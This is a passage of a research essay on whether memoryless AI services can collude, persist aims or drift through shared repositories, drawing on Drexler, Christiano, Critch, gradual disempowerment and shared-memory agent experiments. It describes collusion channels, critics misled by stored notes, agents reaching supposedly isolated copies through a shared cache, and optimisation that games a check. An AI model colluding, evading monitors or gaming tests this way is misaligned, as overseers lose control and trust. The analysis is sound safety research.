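However, these learners kept their weights from one episode to the next, so the track added to an internal memory that lasted for the whole experiment. A billing job, by contrast, starts with no memory of earlier jobs. InfiAgent is better evidence that a system can continue its work from files when it keeps almost nothing else.

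### Drexler's conditions against collusion

One of Drexler's safety proposals relies directly on the absence of memory. In section 20 of the 2019 report, he suggests using very capable question-answering systems to help solve safety problems, with other systems checking their answers. To the familiar objection that the systems might collude to deceive people, Drexler replies that collusion is fragile and that ordinary good design tends to disrupt it. In such a design, different systems compete to propose answers, and varied critics examine the proposals. Any one critic could expose a deception. Some systems have opposing objectives, and each receives only the information its problem requires. Developers also apply the same fixed system to many problems, which produces what he calls "history-blind, single-move decisions".

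History-blindness matters because parties who don't trust each other usually cooperate only when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see and respond to what the others did last time. A system with no information about earlier dealings cannot cooperate in this way.

Drexler reasons that because the systems are fixed and "hence memory-free", they are history-blind. That doesn't follow if they share a store, because the model that runs job 503 can read what job 501 did even if it is fixed and has no memory of its own. A system without memory is ignorant of the past only if its inputs also leave the past out. Drexler does assume, in section 20.2, that developers can constrain those inputs, so his argument holds for question-answering systems whose inputs are constrained in this way. It doesn't extend to billing jobs, which need the repository to do their work, or to his own engineering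 services, which need their shared library.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), a revised version of the section, adds a condition on how systems communicate. Collusion is easier when information can flow between any pair of systems and harder when it must pass through a few limited channels, so he recommends "a sparse, thoughtfully designed communication graph". A repository that every job can read and write is nearly the opposite, because it connects each job to all later ones.

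Drexler does not apply his conditions to shared repositories. If one does, some fail and others survive:

| Condition that hinders collusion | With a repository open to every job |
|---|---|
| Single-move, history-blind decisions | Fails: jobs can read what earlier jobs changed |
| Actions that other systems cannot observe | Fails for any action that leaves a trace |
| Constrained communication | Fails unless someone limits what jobs may write or read |
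| Little shared knowledge of circumstances | Weaker: every job can read the same notes |
| Diversity among the systems | Weaker: they may differ in design but share a history |
| Large numbers, with one defector enough to spoil the plan | Survives |
| Diverse critics and adversarial roles | Survives if the critics judge independently |

The safeguards in the last two rows still offer considerable protection. A critic that compares job 503's changes with the city's request, and runs its own tests, can reject them regardless of the notes in the repository. But a critic that reads the notes can lose its independence without anyone noticing. If job 501 left a note saying that the finance office approved the new format, the critic may not check whether anyone did. One precaution is to show critics the code and the request but not the notes. Critics that run on the same model as the jobs are also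 likely to miss the same errors, so ten of them may add little protection beyond what one provides.

A shared store gives services a channel for collusion but not a motive, and collusion needs both. Job 501 ends before job 503 begins, and whether it could gain anything from what job 503 does depends on how developers train and select the services.

### Work that continues and goals that continue

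The objection is right that Drexler's limits on each run, including short deadlines, do not prevent a series of runs from completing a long, coherent project. Drexler largely agrees on this point, since he expects services to carry out long plans in pieces.

Neither InfiAgent nor the grid experiments tested whether a goal could also persist, arising in one run and lasting through later runs whose clients wanted something else. InfiAgent's user set a task that stayed the same throughout, and Martin and colleagues fixed the reward in the grid experiments. Both sets of experiments showed that work towards an aim fixed from outside could survive with little internal memory.

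For that to happen in the billing software, one job would have to record the aim in some form, and the selection rule $g$ would have to pass it on. Later jobs would have to act on it even though their requests did not mention it, and the city's engineers would have to leave it in place. The misleading line about converting invoices shows how this might start, but a harmful aim would have to get through the same steps hundreds of times.

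Designers can make it much easier for a service to keep an aim across sessions. SemaClaw uses a file called SOUL.md to anchor an agent's persona. Zhu and colleagues intend the file to keep the agent's identity and behaviour consistent from session to session. If such a file contained a long-term aim, every new session could begin by reading it. A service can therefore have a lasting aim without any internal memory if somebody builds it that way, but it doesn't follow that ordinary jobs sharing a repository will acquire one.

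### A memory that people can open

Drexler's side can also reasonably reply that if services are going to have a memory, files are a better place for it than the model. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of AI systems with persistent workspaces, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that knowledge in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is difficult to audit or update precisely. Text files are easier to audit and update. SemaClaw keeps its knowledge base in plain text files that the user can browse and edit on a web page, and the agent sees the changes immediately. Yu and colleagues also count inspection and correction among the advantages of separating stored state from context, though they say high-stakes uses still need validation or human oversight.

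In terms of the InfiAgent equations, people can change $\mathcal{F}$ by editing or deleting files between jobs, or change $g$ so that certain files never reach a job. The city could let each job read the code, the tests and its own request, but not the notes left by other jobs. This would restore part of the history-blindness that Drexler wanted and would not require deleting anything.

Erasing the memory would make the services perform worse, and the test with 80 papers gives a rough idea of how much. Without its files, Claude 4.5 Sonnet covered about a third of the papers instead of all of them, even though it still had a compressed history to work from. The loss would be smaller for jobs that have little to do with each other, such as the pensioners' discount and the new bank format. It could be severe on long projects, where a shared memory raises the most concern, so people may be unwilling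 to erase the memory even if they can.

Erasing the notes also leaves the code, which is a record of what earlier jobs did. Job 503 might find the invoices half converted, infer that somebody had meant to convert them all, and finish the work without having read a plan. The fading track on the grid was a similar memory, though nobody had written it as one. A filter that removes files labelled as notes would miss such traces. The modest gains from the track suggest that they probably carry much less information than an explicit plan, but the city can't delete the traces in its code without deleting its billing software.

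The memory may also pass from files into the models themselves. Drexler expects developers to pool the experience of widely used services and to learn from it centrally. If the city's supplier trained its next model on the repository, a habit that began as a line in one job's notes could end up in the model's parameters, and deleting the file would no longer remove it. Because Drexler keeps development separate from use, people could screen the data before training.

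## The case that influence accumulates without anyone aiming at it

AI services may influence the future without anyone planning it and without any memory of earlier tasks. Many services could each make a harmless contribution, and together the contributions could steer people's lives in a direction nobody chose. If so, stopping job 503 from reading a plan left by job 501 would do little to prevent that influence.

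This argument comes mostly from three texts on AI risk, published between 2019 and 2025. None of them replies to Drexler or deals with code repositories, so applying them to the lasting outputs of bounded services takes extra steps.

### How small changes add up

The city's billing software can again serve as an invented illustration. Suppose it holds back any water bill that is more than $100 above what the household usually pays, so that a clerk can look for a leak or a misread meter. Suppose also that each of the 1,000 jobs does what its client asked and, along the way, raises this threshold by 0.1%. The first job moves it from $100 to $100.10, and an engineer who noticed would probably let that pass. But the changes multiply:

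$$T_{1000} = 100 \times 1.001^{1000} \approx 272$$

The threshold ends about 2.7 times higher than it began. If a misread meter added $200 to a family's bill, a clerk would have checked the bill at the start, but by the end it would be sent without a check.

If each job is equally likely to raise or lower the threshold by 0.1%, most of the changes cancel out. The typical net change then grows only with the square root of the number of jobs:

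$$0.1\% \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2\%$$

In about two cases out of three, the threshold would end between $97 and $103. A slight lean in one direction is enough to change this:

| Direction of the changes | Threshold after 1,000 jobs | Threshold after 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | typically $97 to $103 | typically $90 to $110 |
| 55% up, 45% down | about $110 | about $270 |
| All up | about $272 | over $2 million |

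The last figure is unrealistic, because the clerks would notice that bills had stopped reaching them long before the threshold came near it. Drift like this is most likely to last while it is large enough to matter but too small for people to notice.

Real jobs would rarely all change the same number. The threshold stands for the small, incidental choices an AI service makes during a job, such as accepting an odd entry instead of rejecting it, or adding an exception instead of repairing a rule. These choices may not compound as neatly as percentages do. For the objection to hold, there must also be a reason why they would tend in the same direction and a reason why people would fail to correct them.

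### Optimising what is easy to measure

One reason services lean the same way is that clients reward what they can measure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). If he wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many messages and see which ones work. If he wants to help Bob find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, trial and error doesn't work, because he can't quickly tell whether he helped. Machine learning makes trial and error far easier, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can easily measure and goals they can't.

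He gives the example of police who work to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. At first they might do this by preventing crime, but under enough pressure, they do better by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

Suppose the city's billing department judges changes to its software by how many bills are waiting for a clerk. Every bill the software holds back adds to the queue, while an overcharge that nobody notices adds nothing. Changes that raise the threshold will therefore tend to score well and be kept. This can happen even if the AI has no view about the city's future and nobody at the city wants families to overpay.

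Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing such problems and improving the measures. He thinks that as the system gets more complicated, this repair work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and turns into another process of trial and error with its own easy measure. He doubts there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, because many of them really would be getting richer.

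The first steps of this argument hold for the kind of services Drexler describes. A deadline and a small budget limit how much a service does to pursue its target, but they don't make the target a good one. Drexler's proposal to penalise side effects would help if the penalty covered unnoticed overcharges, but someone would have to think of including them.

The later steps of the argument seem to assume more than bounded services. Christiano describes long-term purposes that AI systems implicitly pursue, and millions of optimisers that together oppose attempts at reform. A LessWrong comment on a summary of his post, *The AI systems in part I of the story*, objects to reading the first half of the post as a story about simple tools, and refers to an exchange between Christiano and Richard Ngo. An argument that assumes only bounded services can therefore support the claim that bad measures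 produce drift, but perhaps not the claim that people eventually lose control of society.

The second half of Christiano's post departs further from Drexler's model, because it concerns systems that seek influence for themselves. Training tries out huge numbers of ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well because good performance is a way to gain it. Such a system has an aim, so this objection differs from the one about drift. Christiano says the danger also exists when the reasoning is spread over a whole economy of interacting agents. He allows that avoiding end-to-end optimisation, in which developers train a whole system on its final result, may help prevent the danger by making the reasoning easier to understand. That gives some support to Drexler's recommendation to build with separate, well-understood parts.

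### When replacing the contributor changes nothing

If the threshold drifts, finding the job responsible and rejecting its change might not stop the drift. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, explains why in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is walking in front.

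His main example is the "production web", a story that begins with software that advises managers. The software becomes so good that managers let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotics, until together they can operate without anything from outside. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive, such as drinking water.

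Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original companies abandon them for digital currencies. The result is the same each time, because competition keeps favouring whoever produces faster. He describes this pressure as a control loop, which brings the process back on course after a disturbance, somewhat as a thermostat does.

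This adds to Christiano's argument by explaining why correcting one contributor may achieve little. Suppose an engineer rejects job 212 because it raised the threshold. The queue is as long as before, and the department still wants it shorter, so job 230 raises the threshold instead. Changing the AI supplier wouldn't necessarily help either. Hiring two more clerks might help, because it would reduce the pressure that made higher thresholds attractive. Critch thinks improving individual systems and reducing the pressure on them are both useful, and he points out that some processes of this type are good. An annual audit that continues no matter who runs the city would be one example.

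His story starts with something close to an AI service, a tool that recommends business decisions to a client. But the automated companies that follow have the loosely stated objective of maximising production in their sector, with no limit on time or resources. Drexler tells developers to avoid goals like this. A city water department has no rival trying to take its customers, so the pressure on it comes from its budget and from suppliers who compete for its contract.

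Christiano himself doubted the story. He asked why a company whose AI really served its shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. In his view, an AI that keeps its owners content with each decision while moving further from what they want is a standard case of misalignment. Critch answered that each company's board might drop its regular checks because they slowed the company down, while wishing that all the other boards would keep theirs. He also treated alignment as a matter of degree, where small shortfalls can compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

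Critch's arithmetic works like the threshold example and has the same weakness, since it assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano thought that preserving human aims would be such a small disadvantage that competition would take an extremely long time to eliminate them. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, added that governments regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them if extinction was coming. This is a fairly strong reply to the end of Critch's story, but it is weaker against small harms, because no government will intervene over a threshold in a billing program.

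### What happens when institutions need fewer people

The drift would still matter less if people noticed it and pushed back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of this pushback has never been deliberate. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on human work, money and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. An economy that depends this much on people's spending and work has to provide much of what they want, even if nobody makes sure that it does.

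If AI does more of the work, states depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live mainly on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Officials also act as a check because they can question an order or use their judgement when a rule produces a silly result. That check could be lost if the AI systems that replace them follow every instruction correctly. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while "each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

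A billing clerk who handles held bills every day knows what a broken meter looks like and sometimes refuses to send a bill that makes no sense. As the threshold rises, fewer bills reach the clerks, so the city needs fewer clerks and trains fewer new ones. The drift therefore leaves fewer people who would have noticed it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar cycle on a larger scale, in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, making that replacement more likely.

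They also argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the state supports people from taxes on AI profits. This replaces their lost income but makes them dependent on a state that has less need of them.

This version is the most compatible of the three with Drexler's model, because it allows every AI system to have a limited task and do it well. It goes beyond the model in assuming that AI replaces people in nearly every important role, that those who hold back lose out to competitors, and that the loss of human power becomes permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power.

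Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that uses AI for all its billing but employs two people who can read the code and have the authority to stop the system is in a very different position from one that has dismissed everybody. Whether cities would keep those two people depends on budgets as much as on AI.

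### Services that share a model

Pressure from clients is one source of shared bias across jobs, and a shared model is another. If all 1,000 jobs run on the same AI model, a habit of that model, such as letting a doubtful bill through instead of interrupting a clerk, can appear in every one of them. Their small choices would then be biased in the same direction even if no information passed between the jobs.

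A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the changes that any two jobs make, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always go the same way. If nobody knows in advance whether the shared habit raises or lowers the threshold, the typical net change on a logarithmic scale is

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

where $n$ is the number of jobs. With 1,000 jobs and no correlation, this gives the earlier 3%. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10%. With a correlation of 0.1, the threshold would typically end near $137 or $73, and with a correlation of 1 it would end at $272 or $37. Even weak similarity between contributors therefore has a large effect when there are many of them.

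Using diverse services reduces the effect. If four models each did a quarter of the jobs, and each had a consistent habit unrelated to the others', the threshold would typically end near $165 or $61. With 25 models, it would end near $122 or $82. Drexler recommends diversity among AI systems to disrupt collusion, but it also helps here, where nobody is colluding.

Buying from several suppliers may provide less diversity than it seems to. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B. They consider the actual harm small, but the case suggests how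 one system's output can lead unrelated systems to behave similarly without anyone intending it.

A shared habit is also hard to recognise from the results. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents fail together, their failure can look exactly like agreement. Several critics running on one model therefore add little protection.

Using a variety of models does not, however, correct a bias that comes from the client. If the billing department rewards a short queue, 25 unrelated models will all arrive at a higher threshold, because that shortens the queue. To remove the bias, the city would have to change what it rewards.

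### Harm without a will

Drexler replies to such arguments that a tropism, a tendency of a whole system, is not a will. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the rising threshold that a hidden agent in the repository wants it to rise. The arithmetic does not depend on such an agent, and the 1,000 jobs would give the same result if each ran on a different continent and its AI knew nothing of the others.

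But the objection doesn't depend on a hidden agent. Families overpay because the threshold is too high, whether or not any agent intended it. Tropisms also work without an agent. Drexler warns that applying broad AI understanding to "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks.

Drexler is more explicit in a comment in the discussion of Critch's post, *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear*. Christiano had asked how companies could stop benefiting their shareholders, and Drexler questioned whether they have that goal today. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. It can also make its customers dependent and exploit them, even though some of them own its shares, or destroy a competitor whose shares its shareholders also own. Each of these harms shareholders without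 anyone having to aim at it. Drexler calls the confusion between share value and the good of shareholders "potentially lethal", so he doesn't argue that the absence of a will rules out harm.

The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do. An agent that wanted a higher threshold might hide its changes or make them while the engineers were on holiday. Ordinary drift involves no such evasion, so the city could stop it with one automatic test that rejects any threshold above $100. This supports Drexler's view that such problems are easier to handle than a hostile planner.

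How long the advantage lasts depends on what caused the drift. If the changes came from a habit of the model, the test would probably stop it. If they came from the demand for a short queue, later jobs might satisfy both the test and the demand by changing how the software calculates a household's usual bill. The threshold would stay at $100, but fewer bills would exceed it. From outside, this can look a lot like resistance even if no job was meant to get around the test, because the department would keep the changes that made the queue shorter.

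### What AI changes about an old process

One could also reply that institutions have always developed this way. Tax codes, building rules and languages come from countless small contributions, and nobody chose the result as a whole. People have lived with this for thousands of years, often well. Christiano admits that, in the short term, the forces he fears look much like corporate lobbying and the familiar problem of agents who serve themselves instead of their principals. Anyone making the objection therefore needs to explain what is different when the contributors are AI services.

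One difference is that human programmers making two changes a week would take almost ten years to make 1,000 changes, while the AI jobs could finish in six weeks. Over those ten years, the city might hold two or three elections and nine annual audits, and thousands of residents would have a chance to complain. The threshold would end at $272 either way, but with the AI jobs, all the usual occasions for noticing and correcting it would come after the change instead of during it.

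Volume is harder to judge, but Anthropic's figures are high. The company published its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, in October 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from the filing that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

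This is only one company, and it is unusual because it makes the model it uses. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more influence, and The Decoder noted that the real productivity gain was unclear. But eight times as much code per engineer leaves much less human attention for each line, unless other tools make up the difference, and small choices like the one that moved the threshold are the easiest to overlook.

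Similarity between contributors may be the most important difference, because it determines whether more contributions cancel out or add up. Human contributors are not independent of each other either, since engineers read the same textbooks and lawyers in one country attend similar schools. But 50 engineers who make 1,000 changes over ten years have different experiences, and some dislike each other's work. If one model makes all 1,000 changes, its habits can enter every one of them.

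Similarity also makes correction easier. If the city discovers that the model prefers to let doubtful bills through, it can add one sentence to the instructions that every job receives, and the supplier can correct the habit in the next version. Changing a habit shared by 50 engineers takes training and persuasion, and may not be complete until some of them retire. But the correction to the model would apply only to new jobs, so the changes already in the repository would stay there until somebody found and fixed them.

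Kulveit and colleagues would add that the greatest difference, which speed, volume and similarity don't measure, is that human institutions have always needed people to keep them running, however badly they have drifted. These institutions have also tended to collapse when they stopped supporting basic human needs. A billing system that needs no clerks could go on working long after it had stopped serving the residents well, and its own records might look excellent.

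## Do separate runs in fact connect through what they leave?

The threshold in the city's billing software can drift without any contact between jobs, but a plan can pass from job 501 to job 503 only if the jobs are connected. The claim that stored outputs act as a memory therefore depends on later runs picking up what earlier ones left. InfiAgent's agents did this because their designers built them to. The harder question is whether agents do it when nobody has arranged it or told them that other agents exist.

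Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a word they first used for termites. Each termite responds to what others have already built, so a nest takes shape without any termite directing the rest. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out a general version by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, with four parts: an agent that acts, a medium that keeps traces, the trace itself, and a rule that links the trace to later actions. A software repository can be the medium. The billing jobs clearly have the first three parts. The open question is whether they have the fourth, a rule that leads a job to act on a trace it comes across.

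In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared software cache, according to an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of connection on a much smaller scale, using a shared store that they could switch on and off.

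### Four agents and a scratchpad

Each trial had four agents running on the same model. Each agent received a short arithmetic task and could take up to 20 steps. At each step it could list the names of the entries in a store, read an entry, write one, or submit its answer. The researchers described the store to each agent as attached to "this workspace" and as existing "so that long assignments do not have to recompute intermediate work", but all four agents used the same store. Their instructions didn't mention other agents, and the entries didn't show who had written them.

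Two of the agents each had one of the two numbers needed for a calculation. In one trial with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B (34), multiply it by C_A, and report the product. It could not work out C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838 (39), because only its partner had that number. The partner could not work out C_B for the same reason. The other two agents each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence, which they could do alone.

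The trial took just under three minutes:

1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Each wrote down its own result. The pair saved 34 as C_B and 39 as C_A. The two sequence agents both chose the name "eighth_term", so the second one's 77 replaced the first one's 52.
3. The pair listed the store again and saw each other's entries. The first sequence agent read "eighth_term" and got 77.
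4. Each member of the pair read the other's value. The sequence agents submitted their answers.
5. The pair listed the store once more.
6. Both submitted 1326, the correct product.

The sequence agent that got 77 back could see from the sequence that the value was wrong, so it noted the error and submitted 52 instead. The pair could not check each other's halves, and would presumably have used a wrong value as readily as a right one. The billing jobs would meet both situations. A job can test an inherited rounding function, but if it finds a note that the bank rejects any other format, it can only believe the note or ignore it.

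### Nine models, tested twice

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. The table below compares the original with the rebuilt version that used the same wording. "Reading" means at least one agent read an entry last written by another agent. "Joint success" means both members of the pair submitted the right answer.

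| Model | Reading, original | Reading, rebuilt | Joint success, original | Joint success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | no estimate | 34 of 50 | no estimate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
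| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The totals vary because the researchers excluded trials in which a member of the pair had a technical failure, mostly replies that the software could not process. These exclusions removed 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 rebuilt trials.

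A model's size and price had little to do with whether it connected with its copies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so every time and the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever. Most of the difference came from how often the models saved results. In the original version, the pair running on Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved one in 100 trials, so there was nothing to find, while the pair running on GPT-6 Astra saved one in every trial. The models hardly differed in how often they read entries that were available. In 501 trials across both versions, a listing showed an agent an entry that another had written, and in 493 of those trials an agent read such an entry.

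The exact rates vary with the model and the wording of its instructions. When the second researcher ran a version with different wording, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in 41 of 50 trials but reached joint success in only 13. Most other models fell to zero or close to it. Some of that drop was caused by the software, which threw out all 50 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model tended to write a little prose before its answer. A city therefore couldn't use a figure such as 50 of 50, which comes from one model with one set of instructions, to predict what its own jobs would do.

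### What opens the channel and what closes it

In a follow-up, Abrahamsson and colleagues replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent, without changing the instructions. With GPT-6 Astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 trials to none in the original system and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt one. The agents still saved their halves in every trial, and they used the store more than before, listing and rereading it for a value that never arrived. The agents must have connected through the shared store, since it was the only thing the researchers had removed.

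In a second change, the researchers removed "check your workspace again before submitting" from a sentence that also asked agents to keep working through obstacles. Reading between GPT-6 Astra's agents then fell from 50 of 50 trials to 1 of 50 in both systems. This is a large effect for such an ordinary instruction, but most of it can be explained from the step-by-step logs. Each agent looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty, and its partner usually wrote one step later. In the original system, 99 of 100 agents looked again after their partner had written when they had the instruction, and none did without it. Many agents also stopped saving their halves when the instruction was removed, so often there would have been nothing to see.

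Removing the instruction did not clearly reduce reading in every case. For GPT-5.4 mini, it cut reading from 33 trials to 11 in the original system but made no clear difference in the rebuilt one, where malformed replies had already removed many trials. Claude Sonnet 5 read so rarely with the instruction that removing it could not reduce reading by much.

In this experiment, the second look was necessary only because the agents worked at the same time. Job 503 starts after job 502 has finished, so everything job 502 wrote is already there when job 503 first looks.

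### A value that was there from the start

One condition in the follow-up comes close to that situation. The researchers put both halves of the calculation, with no author attached, into the store before any agent started, and ran four of the models.

| Model | Joint success, original | Joint success, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
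| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48 of 50 | 32 of 32 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost never connected when the store began empty, but now they used the stored value nearly every time. They typically listed the store at the first step and read the value at the second. The instruction to check again remained, but it probably made little difference when the first look was enough.

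This is the study's most important result for anyone relying on a model's habits as a safeguard. Gemini 3.7 Flash would pick up whatever a different model or a person had left in the store, but a city that had tested it with an empty store would have seen no connection in 100 trials and might have concluded that its runs stay separate.

This condition still only loosely resembles the billing jobs. The researchers supplied a correct value under the exact name the task used, and the agents could not finish without it. A real repository holds thousands of entries, some of them out of date, and a job's request seldom names the one it needs. The stored value also did not come from an agent that had finished an earlier job, so this condition provides evidence only about whether runs read from the store, not about whether they write to it.

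### Reading a value is different from cooperating

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish three claims. Their counts establish the first, that agents read one another's outputs. The private store and the values supplied in advance establish the second, that these outputs changed what the agents reading them did. The team found no support for the third, that agents wrote outputs for others to read, and some evidence against it. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results just as often when nobody else could see them, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves.

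The readers' recorded reasoning supports the same conclusion. Of 381 agents in the pair that read another agent's entry in the original trials, 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process. Nearly all of those mentions came before the agent had seen anyone else's entry, so they were guesses based on the wording of the task. The other agents seem to have been looking up a variable whose name they already knew.

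Some apparent connections were accidents. In the version with different wording, GPT-5 nano's agents read another agent's value in 17 trials without ever listing the store's contents. They saved a number, mostly under a name such as "calc" or "temp", and read back one that another agent had since saved under the same name. None of these trials ended in joint success. Someone counting cross-agent reads could therefore mistake a clash of file names for teamwork.

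The tasks were also tiny, and the agents in each trial were copies of one model. Perhaps more important for the argument about bounded services, nobody's interests conflicted. An agent that read its partner's value was doing what its own task required. The experiment did not test whether an agent would follow a stored instruction unrelated to its request, as job 502 would have to do to advance job 501's plan uninvited.

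### Runs that follow one another

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied a longer series of runs. They called three agents in each of 100 cycles, and the agents had no memory of earlier cycles. Their instructions were little more than to continue their work and "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" The agents shared a text store whose entries decayed. After about three cycles, letters and digits in an entry were likely to become corrupted, and after about 16, the system deleted the entry.

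Anything that lasted much longer than 16 cycles must therefore have survived by repetition. Jones and Hauert looked for invented names and phrases that the agents used at least ten times over 20 cycles or more, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They excluded terms that appeared in more than one of their ten series, to avoid counting those the models tend to produce anyway. Some of the remaining names lasted for almost all 100 cycles. The agents kept them in use by rereading old text, summarising it and writing it down again, so that newer copies remained after the older ones were gone.

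Deleting old notes may not be enough to control a shared memory. The city could delete every note in its repository after a month, and the content could still last for years if some job copied it into a new note each month.

The agents were also very selective about what they read. The stores grew to around 100 to 150 entries, but in a typical cycle the three agents together opened only about eight. In some series they never went back to about two-fifths of what they had written. Most of what a job leaves in a large store may therefore never be read or affect later jobs.

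Jones and Hauert ran only ten series and did not compare their store with one that kept everything, so they can't tell whether decay caused the behaviour. The agents could also send each other messages, although these decayed too. They were told to continue their work, so they had good reason to look for earlier work. An agent asked to fix a due date in a billing job has less reason to do so.

### Do later agents improve on what they find?

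The outputs of bounded services could grow into something powerful only if later runs built on earlier ones, as engineers build on earlier work. A series of runs could instead preserve text without improving anything.

Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) studied this with hundreds of initially identical language-model agents in a simulated world called SwarmWorld. The agents built devices and wrote the programs that controlled them. According to Abrahamsson and colleagues, later agents used devices left by earlier ones as blueprints to copy and refine. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a research institute's summary of the work, adds that the researchers removed the agents before the simulator tested the devices under unfamiliar disturbances. The test therefore covered only the lasting output. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing device, rather than when it received a message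 from another agent.

The societies ended up with a broader and more resilient set of devices than a strong baseline in which agents searched in isolation and the researchers kept the best result. But isolated search remained competitive for the single best device, so inheritance seems to have helped more with range than with peak quality. A city's billing software, which has hundreds of special cases, perhaps needs range more than peak quality.

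*TerraLingua* (2026) describes another simulated world, in which language-model agents look for food on a grid and die when they run out of energy or reach the end of a fixed lifespan. They can leave texts that others may read, revise or destroy. One agent left path markers that others later used to find their way and gather food. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy, and eventually to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of the food. This looks like cumulative building, but a language model inferred afterwards which texts descended from which, so these links are partly that model's interpretation. The agents also carried a short memory from step to step and could talk to their neighbours.

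Another series of texts from *TerraLingua* bears on whether an aim can travel through a store. At step 2603 an agent posted an order for all beings to report to one location and threatened anyone who refused. About 60 steps later the grid held a declaration of autonomy, followed by several manifestos against mandates and then a new order. The agents clearly responded to the stored commands, but some did so by writing against them, so a command left in a shared store can reach later agents without making them obey.

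Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, got a more discouraging result with an older kind of agent, which followed fixed rules on a grid with food and hazards. These simple agents could remember places themselves, leave fading markers for others, or do both. Their score combined the area they explored, how efficiently they found food, and how often they coordinated.

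| What the agents had | Average score over 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Own memory and markers | 1,654 |
| Own memory only | 1,564 |
| Random movement | 1,117 |
| Neither memory nor markers | 927 |
| Markers only | 910 |

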